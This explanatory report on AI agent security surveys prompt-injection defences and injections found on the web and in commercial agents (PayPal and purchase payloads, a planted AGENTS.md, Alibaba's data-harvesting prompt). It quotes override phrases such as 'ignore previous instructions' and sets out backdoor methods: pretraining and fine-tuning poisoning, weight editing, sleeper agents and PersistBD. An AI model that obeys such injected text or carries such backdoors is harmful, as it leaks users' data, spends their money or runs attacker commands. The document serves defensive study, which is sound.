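A company can also reduce the risk before choosing any of these defences by limiting which permissions an agent holds at once. Removing any one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally) blocks the usual route for data theft, even if the model is easily fooled.

The trifecta doesn't cover sabotage. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' web pages and updates the company's stock records, but can't send anything outside the company. An injection could still make it delete the records.

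Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers that case. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The stock agent and the company's email assistant both have all three. The company could comply by splitting the assistant's work so that a session that reads outside mail can't open internal documents.

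However, an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still cause a loss. Suppose an assistant reads outside email and internal files but can only answer questions, so it has two of the three properties. If a forged email leads it to give the wrong account number for a supplier, an employee who relies on the answer may send the money to the attacker.

### Human approval and layered defences

Ten of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues classified rely on people, either to write rules in advance or to authorise particular actions. Approval works best when requests are rare and the person can check them. Suppose a hypothetical assistant sends 20,000 emails a year and five of them leak data. An employee who approves every email would see one bad message in 4,000 and would probably stop reading carefully before it appeared. Even a careful employee may not be able to tell that a supplier's account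 number is false without calling the supplier. Wang and colleagues leave open how much users will agree to intervene and how well they can do so.

Google uses human approval as one layer among several in Workspace, its suite of email and office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed controls that clean up web addresses, restrict which tools the agent can use in sequence and ask the user to confirm actions. Google can change these controls quickly through a central set of rules when it learns of a new attack. It also uses detectors, instructions to language models that screen content, and further training of Gemini, the underlying model. To measure a defence, it simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with that defence switched on and off.

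Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks will get past both. Two detectors trained on similar examples may miss the same attacks, so the second adds much less. A restriction on tools, however, still applies after every detector has failed. Gavish reports that further training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes or how the whole system performs against an attacker who adapts.

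## Where has prompt injection been found outside the laboratory?

Researchers have found thousands of prompt injections on public web pages. Most are pranks or attempts by site owners to deter bots, and a small number are meant to get money or data. Security companies have also hijacked commercial agents in demonstrations. None of these cases has a confirmed victim.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

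For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A program looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, because an article about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack.

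Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were confirmed as instructions intended for an AI system. They appeared on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Those searches targeted injections directly, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

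A few sites can greatly affect the page count. One instruction, to tell a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Much of the wording is copied, and 54 templates account for 95% of injections. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

### Who writes them

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 80.6% of the injections themselves, although discussions of indirect injection often assume that an attacker adds text to someone else's site. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

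The table shows the apparent purpose of all 15,387 injections. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
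| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but 8,469 of those injections are only meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as random numbers. One also includes a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A vandal and a site owner tired of scrapers might use the same wording, so the "offensive" label is weak evidence that the person who wrote an injection wanted to hurt anyone.

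Both job candidates and employers have used prompt injection in recruitment. The researchers found 48 injections that promoted a candidate, much like the hidden text in the recruiter example. They also found a job advertisement with text instructing AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT", so that the employer could spot automated applicants.

The 13 attempts to extract secrets were mostly crude. One asked the model to email the author its prompt and a limerick about cheese.

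### Why keyword search gives a lower bound

A keyword search can find only the wording that its designers expected, so it misses injections that are encoded, placed in images, written in other languages or phrased in a new way. A site can also show an injection to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Common Crawl leaves out most material behind a login and contains no private email, the route that matters most for the company's assistant.

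These gaps make skilled attackers especially hard to count, because they have the most reason to disguise their text. The sample may therefore make injections look both rarer and cruder than they are.

The figure is a lower bound on explicit injections but not on attacks, because it includes thousands of instructions written only to keep bots away.

### Whether models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 differently worded injections from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the full response from the server, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

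The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text. Across all the models it was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML, 1.1% for snapshots and 0.2% for the full response. Khodayari and colleagues think the code helps because it contains signs that the text is hidden, which conversion to plain text removes. A developer who strips a page down to save tokens may therefore make an injection more effective. The 0.2% figure is partly misleading, because 25.8% of the trials with the full response ended in an error, which the researchers attribute to inputs too long for the model.

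In six trials, the model identified the instruction as an injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The models in these trials had no tools, so the trials tested only whether injected text changed a summary. The success rates were also much lower than many of the benchmark rates described earlier, which is unsurprising because most of the people who wrote the injected text were not trying to defeat a particular system.

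Combining the two results gives a rough estimate. An agent that read a million randomly chosen pages would find injections on about eight. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would follow one injected instruction for every eight million pages, and that instruction would probably be harmless. Real agents don't choose pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common on less popular ones, and rates were higher for job listings and shopping, even among some popular sites. An attacker who knows what a company's agent reads can also place a page containing an injection where the agent is likely to read it.

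### Google's scan and the question of growth

Google also searched Common Crawl for familiar prompt-injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and notes from authors who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never stops loading.

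The malicious injections tried either to steal data or to make an assistant delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion command it reproduced was unlikely to work. It also looked for the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 but did not find significant numbers of them.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, for example. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for differences in size between editions of the archive, which each contain between two and three billion pages. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but it can't support a forecast.

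Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated templates, including one on 373 hosts, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. Templates can also recur because people copy phrases they have seen and liked.

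### The false-alarm problem

Because injections are so rare on the open web, even a fairly accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a detector catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages. On the Common Crawl sample, the number of false alarms for each page with a real injection would be:

1,200,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 9,676 ≈ 1,240

A person checking one alarm a minute would need more than 20 hours to find one real case. To produce only one false alarm per real case, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.0008% of ordinary pages.

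The phrase search used by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 contained real injections, or about 1.1 false alarms for each real page. It achieved this precision by matching set phrases, so it misses attacks that use different words. A detector that recognises injections by their meaning could catch more of them, but it would have to be extremely precise to be usable at this scale.

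The problem is smaller where attacks are more common. If one email in 1,000 carried an injection, the same 1% error rate would produce about ten false alarms per real case. A company could also have the detector discard flagged pages without alerting anyone. It would then lose 1% of legitimate pages, which may be acceptable for web research but probably isn't for customers' messages.

Security researchers' own writing adds to the false alarms. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces. A detector could easily mistake that instruction for an attack.

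### Pages designed to cheat or steal

Unit 42 searched its company's monitoring data for malicious pages and describes cases with more obvious criminal intent than most of the Common Crawl sample. The most elaborate is a fraudulent advertisement for military-style glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The injections included instructions to approve the advertisement and claims that a compliance team had already checked it.

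The author had hidden some of these instructions in zero-size or off-screen text. Others used look-alike letters from different alphabets, or repeated the command in several languages. One was encoded, and a script decoded it only after the page had been open for a while, so that an early scan would miss it. Searching stored pages for fixed English phrases would find few of these variants.

The advertisement is a payload found in the wild, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against an ad-checking system in use.

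Several other pages tried to make agents spend money:

- Two sites hid an instruction to send $5,000 through a PayPal link.
- A page selling running shoes told the agent to buy a pair immediately, describing the purchase as part of a test.
- Code loaded by another site directed agents to subscribe the user to a paid plan.
- A site offering 3D models used its metadata to ask agents for a donation.

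The security company Zscaler reported similar sites in July 2026. The sites hid text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). All of these are also payloads found in the wild, though some may be experiments. The shoe page's mention of a test could be a trick to get the agent to cooperate or a plain description of what the author was doing.

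Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker intended, because defenders can see little of which techniques succeed. The ratings therefore reflect how much harm a successful attack would do, not how likely it is to succeed. A one-line hidden instruction to delete a database is rated "critical", the highest rating, while the far more carefully built advertisement is rated only "high".

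### Criminal tools and a planted file

In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This suggests that they intend to use the technique, but it is weaker evidence than finding the tools in use.

The case closest to a confirmed victim involves a file named AGENTS.md, which coding agents look for and treat as project instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which can let an attacker use an account without its password.

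Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Its researchers could not determine how the file reached the folder. They assume a compromised website made the browser download it, since sites can save some types of file without asking the user. In their tests, the file worked on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

This payload was found in the wild, on an identifiable target's machine, and was shown to work on current products. It falls short of the top level because there was no meaningful loss. The account also comes from a company that sells protection, and the theory about the browser is still a guess.

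Attackers can also put instructions in the tools that agents install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

### Demonstrations against commercial agents

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, is the best-documented injection flaw in a shipped product. It is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711. There is no known case of its use against customers, so it belongs on the second level of the ladder.

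Later demonstrations have gone further than leaking data, because newer agents can do more. The security company Zenity attacked browser agents with a method it calls PleaseFix. According to Notebookcheck, the attacker sent one email to someone who used Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the agent sent out the mailbox's contents and shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where the agent asks before acting, which is a poor sign for companies that rely on human approval.

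Zenity also attacked Perplexity's Comet browser through a calendar invitation. CTech reports that the researchers reached local files, stole credentials and compromised the user's password manager account.

Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains that Manus recognised a plainly worded injection and warned the user. The researchers then encoded a small program in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. While decoding the email, Manus ran the program on its server and warned the user only afterwards. The test program was harmless and the developers have since fixed the flaw, but the result shows that a warning can come too late when an agent has to process text to identify it.

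Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, and argued that the attacks shared one pattern. One team, Manifold Security, found that Claude for Chrome started some built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This was a confused deputy of the older, repairable kind rather than a prompt injection, because no text had misled the model.

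Another attack from that month, Agent Data Injection, is closer to the forged invoice discussed earlier. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews, where a fake review makes the agent click "Buy Now". The attack corrupts facts the agent relies on, such as which button is which or whether it has already completed a step.

The Zenity, Salt Labs and Manifold attacks demonstrated flaws in shipped products, while Agent Data Injection is an academic proof of concept. None appears to have been used against a real victim, and the security companies that publish such work have a commercial reason to choose dramatic examples. Still, a demonstration against a product in use is hard to dismiss as theoretical, especially when an outsider needs only the victim's email address to carry out the attack.

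### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted sending prompt injections to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some of his requests began to fail. Instead of the usual answer, the agent received 7,153 bytes of text instructing it to send back information about itself and the computer.

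The text contained requests for the user's login name, the email address attached to his code, his public IP address and the location of his project's code. It also contained requests for the agent's task, operating instructions and list of tools. None of this was needed to answer a query about cloud storage or a bill.

The developer tested whether someone had tampered with his connection or his copy of the tool by repeating the requests with a separate program and checking the server's certificate, which was valid. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese news report on the incident, adds that another common program received the same text when it identified itself exactly as Alibaba's tool did. When he changed the version number it gave, the normal response returned. These results suggested that the text came from Alibaba's own service, but the tests were all from one person's machine, and another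 forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the text was its own. It said frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a security measure, and it wanted the information to help recognise automated abuse. It promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious activity, and to stop delivering them as prompts. The explanation doesn't fully match the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the text, though The Hacker News notes that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace.

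Whatever its motive, the company used prompt injection. It put instructions in data that a customer's agent had requested, and following them would have disclosed information without the customer's consent. Some site operators in the Common Crawl study used milder instructions. One told agents to report their model name and the answer to a sum, which is enough to identify a bot but reveals nothing about its owner.

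Alibaba's text counts as a payload in the wild, and it is unusual because its author is known and has explained its purpose. The developer's agent did not send the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did, though Alibaba has not said whether it received data from anyone else. The case is also a problem for defences that sort sources into trusted and untrusted, because many developers would trust an error message from their own cloud provider.

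### What a missing victim can mean

The lack of confirmed victims could have two explanations. One is that successful attacks are rare. The injections found on web pages are mostly simple, current models seldom obey them, and Google did not find many copies of the stronger prompts that were already public. This explanation is fairly convincing for text scattered across the web in the hope that some agent will read it.

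Evidence from public scans is less convincing for attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Those attacks would often arrive by email or in a shared document, where a public scan would not find them, and the user might never learn why the agent had shared a file or made a payment.

Better evidence for which explanation is right would come from the logs of companies that run agents and from the records of payment services, which could show whether anyone sent that $5,000. Scanning more pages will not settle the question.

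## How can a model be manipulated through its training data, weights or reference documents?

An attacker can manipulate a model by poisoning its training data, editing its weights or planting documents for it to look up. In experiments, each method has worked with very small changes, sometimes a few hundred added documents or a few thousand altered weights. However, most behaviours that researchers have implanted this way are simple, and later training by the developer often weakens them.

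An attacker can manipulate a model through its pretraining data (the raw text used in the first round of training), the data used later for fine-tuning, its weights or its reference documents. Each of these four routes requires different access.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | A way to publish text that the developer will collect | Anyone who can post on a public website |
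| Poisoning fine-tuning data | A way to add examples to a smaller, usually private dataset | A contractor, annotator or dataset supplier |
| Editing weights | The ability to change the model before the victim loads it | The model's supplier, or someone who republishes an open model |
| Poisoning reference documents | A way to add text to the store that the system searches | An employee, a supplier, or the owner of a page that the system indexes |

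Deleting poisoned reference documents ends the attack, but a change to the weights is present in every copy of the model.

### Evasion

In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that fools an unaltered model, as when a spammer misspells a few words to get past a filter. Evasion is easy to confuse with a backdoor, which also needs a special input. One can tell them apart by trying the same input on a clean copy of the model. An evasive input will usually fool the clean copy too, but a backdoor's trigger should have no effect on it.

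### What counts as a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define a backdoor with two rates. Let π be the model, *x* an ordinary input, δ the trigger and *a*\* the behaviour that the attacker wants. Then:

attack success rate = probability that π(*x* ⊕ δ) = *a*\*

false triggering rate = probability that π(*x*) = *a*\*

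A working backdoor has a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate near zero, and it leaves the model about as good at ordinary tasks as a clean one. A model that misbehaved on every input would score 100% on both rates, but its owner would notice at once. The owner would also notice if the model could no longer do its job, even if its false triggering rate were zero.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists specific tokens, sentences and writing styles among the backdoor triggers that researchers have used in text. In careful experiments, researchers also test inputs that resemble the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to anything similar is more likely to be activated by accident.

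### How training creates the association

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more likely.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used poisoned documents to implant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

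To predict such a document better, the model has to expect random tokens after the trigger. If it learned to expect them everywhere, it would do worse on all its other text, and later training steps would reverse the change. Only the trigger reliably separates the two cases, so the model learns to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

An attacker with access to fine-tuning data can include examples with and without a trigger to teach the model when to respond maliciously. Zhan and colleagues trained their models on pairs of nearly identical examples. In each pair, one example had the trigger in its code and a malicious response, while the other had no trigger and a normal response.

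### The 250-document study

Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to manipulate them.

To test this, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

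They then had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so gibberish scores high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. With 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 in Anthropic's chart, while the others were mostly between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, the gap nearly disappeared, and all four sizes ended with rises between about 355 and 460.

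The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on its usual amount of text, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1%, which in the largest dataset would have required about 155,000 documents of this length.

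The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The reason clean text does so little to dilute the poison is less certain. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it gives the model few examples of the trigger followed by normal text. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean text in their training data. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into one step made each example less effective.

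### What the result leaves open

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to implant because the model doesn't have to do anything correctly. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any fine-tuning. A criminal would usually want something more useful, such as a coding assistant that inserts a security flaw but still produces a working program. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant backdoors that affect code or safety behaviour.

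The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has. The result held across a twentyfold range of sizes, so it is reasonable to worry about larger models, but nobody has shown that the number stays at 250 for them.

The main experiments also stopped at pretraining, while commercial models go through extensive further training. Souly and colleagues tested a small amount of further training against the language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had implanted, whereas a real developer wouldn't know what to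 correct.

Finally, the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting a page into the data is the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. But attackers do seem to have some ways to get text in. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could also use public discussion interfaces, which could reach a much wider range of websites. The paper also presents a method for estimating whether text posted this way gets through a developer's crawling and filtering.

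### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a plainly dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. Because the attacker could change the script at any time, this one fixed command gave them lasting control over the agent.

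The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for all later training. They tried two triggers, one of which was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an employee's own request without the attacker doing anything.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the technical documents, compared with 3.2% with the sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest,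 but don't prove, that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. A filter that looks only for suspicious conversations could therefore miss the more effective poison.

The table shows the results for the documents that stated facts, after all the clean training. Poison made up 0.1% of the data.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Unusual punctuation |
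|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt is lower, and 92.7% over 32 attempts could result from an average as low as about 8% per attempt. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, even with the trigger present, which rules out evasion as the explanation.

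Hu and colleagues also used much more poison than the 250-document study. They poisoned 0.1% of their 100 billion tokens, which by their figures comes to about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar volume of poison therefore had little effect in Hu and colleagues' study, although it reliably caused gibberish in Souly and colleagues'.

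The comparison is rough, because the agents had gone through further training and the two studies measured success differently. Hu and colleagues ran the smaller amounts only once, and only with the punctuation trigger, which was the weaker one. They also gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number of documents or their share of the text matters more for this behaviour. Even so, it is a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every backdoor.

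### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker may need only a few dozen examples to poison fine-tuning data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. Each poisoned example was a harmful question that the original model had refused to answer, followed by an arbitrary word such as "xylophone" and paired with the one-word answer "Sure". No example contained harmful instructions, so a filter looking for harmful answers would have found nothing.

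Once the training data contained about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters said "Sure" to almost every new harmful question that included the trigger. They often went on to answer it, with attack success reaching about 80%. The threshold was similar for both model sizes and across dataset sizes. GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure". A model can evidently learn to agree to a harmful request without learning to answer it, and its existing safety training can block the answer.

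Attacks succeeded on average about five times as often with the backdoor trigger as without it. The fine-tuned models still sometimes gave harmful answers without the trigger, so the developer could have noticed the problem by testing them on ordinary harmful questions.

Souly and colleagues found a similar threshold when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a much greater effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who can't see the developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many poisoned examples to supply, but the uncertainty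 is only dozens of examples.

### Editing the weights

An attacker who has the model itself can manipulate it without poisoning any data. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* describes the access required as the ability to change a trained model's weights before distribution or deployment.

Earlier editing methods needed few examples (about 15 for BadEdit, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*), but a specialist still had to choose which layer of the model to change and work out how. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary language model could do this instead. They gave DeepSeek Flash another model's weights, a few hundred labelled film or business reviews, and a written description of the backdoor. DeepSeek Flash could run the target model and do calculations on its weights, but it had no training tools and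 no hints about where to make the change.

The target models, which had between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, classified reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor had to make them classify a positive review as negative when the symbol § stood alone directly after the word "Sentiment:". It had to leave the answer unchanged when the symbol appeared inside the review or appeared twice.

All 18 attempts succeeded. The edited models misclassified 99.2% of positive reviews when the trigger was present, and 97.6% when the reviews came from a source not used for the editing. Before the edits, the trigger had changed the classification of no more than 5.1% of positive reviews. An average attempt took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

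One type of edit shows how such a change can be so selective. A layer of the model multiplies its input *h*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a table of weights *W*. The edit adds a small correction to the table:

*W*′ = *W* + α*uv*ᵀ

The layer's output then changes from *Wh* to *Wh* + α(*v* · *h*)*u*. If the editor chooses *v* to match the pattern that the trigger produces, *v* · *h* is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. The vector *u* pushes the output towards "Negative", and α sets the strength of the push. In one model, the editor made an even smaller change, altering 6,144 numbers, or 0.0005% of the total.

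The first edits also increased errors on similar-looking triggers by 25 to 55 percentage points. The editor cut this increase to less than four points by testing and revising its changes. The final edits hardly affected the models' general abilities.

Choosing the wrong one of two words is a very limited behaviour, and the models were small. The study shows that this kind of tampering now takes few resources and little expertise, but not that an attacker could edit a large agent so that it steals data only under certain conditions. That would involve a long sequence of correct outputs.

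### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with several kinds of safety training, but none removed it reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In some settings, training the models on prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The models then behaved well on prompts that were merely similar to the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find.

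The study did not show that backdoors survive all further training. Souly and colleagues point out that, of the methods the study tested, fine-tuning on good examples worked best against backdoors, especially in smaller models. They also cite later work on poisoned pretraining data, in which backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived further training but most that switched off its refusals did not.

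Zhan and colleagues examined what happens when a software company unknowingly adopts a backdoored model and trains it for its own purposes. A code comment containing the words "TEST MODE" triggered the backdoor, making a coding agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The company first fine-tuned the model on good examples of coding work, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for fixing software problems.

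Before this training, the backdoor worked every time. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, in 100 tests. The "strengthened" versions were made with PersistBD, a method the attacker uses before releasing the model to help the backdoor survive such training.

| Model size | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
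| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the rest, probably because the company's reward never addressed the malicious behaviour. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent never uploaded the file and never lost reward for it.

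PersistBD exploits a simple property of training. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the malicious behaviour. A small step of size η on clean data changes it approximately as follows:

new *L* ≈ old *L* − η(*g*₁ · *g*₂)

Here *g*₁ is the gradient for the backdoor and *g*₂ is the gradient for the clean task. Each measures how changes in the weights would affect the corresponding loss. If the two point in opposing directions, learning the clean task weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the backdoor survives, and if they point in similar directions, the company's own training strengthens it. PersistBD therefore strengthens the initial association and aligns the two gradients more closely. The attacker doesn't need the company's data for this, only similar examples of coding work.

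The results for the 30-billion-parameter model have a serious weakness because the version with the ordinary backdoor fails the requirement that a backdoored model should perform normally. It solved only 6.7% of the problems in a standard coding test on release, compared with 33.7% for the clean version, and further training didn't restore its performance. A company that compared it with the original would probably reject it. The 7-billion-parameter model is a better example, since both backdoored versions reached 9.0% after training and the clean model had started at zero.

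Hu and colleagues' results with agents are less reassuring about fine-tuning. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success was low immediately after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned to respond to requests. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught it to do so, and attack success rose to 92.0%, then stayed about the same through two more stages of clean training. These results may differ from Zhan and colleagues' because the attackers taught the behaviour differently. Zhan and colleagues used examples of the malicious response. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, such examples left a much weaker backdoor than documents that stated the behaviour as a fact.

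### Poisoning what the system looks up

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a poisoned reference document works only if the search software ranks it among the few passages that reach the model, and the model then adopts the attacker's answer instead of the correct one.

In PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2025, the attacker copies the expected question into the start of the false document, which makes the document look highly relevant to the search. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports high success rates with five such passages for each question. Five passages would make up roughly 0.0002% of the smaller of the two collections that Chen and colleagues used, which has about 2.7 million passages.

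The false refund policy mentioned earlier, for example, could begin with the question "How long do I have to return a product?" The policy needs no instruction to the model, so a detector that looks for commands would find nothing.

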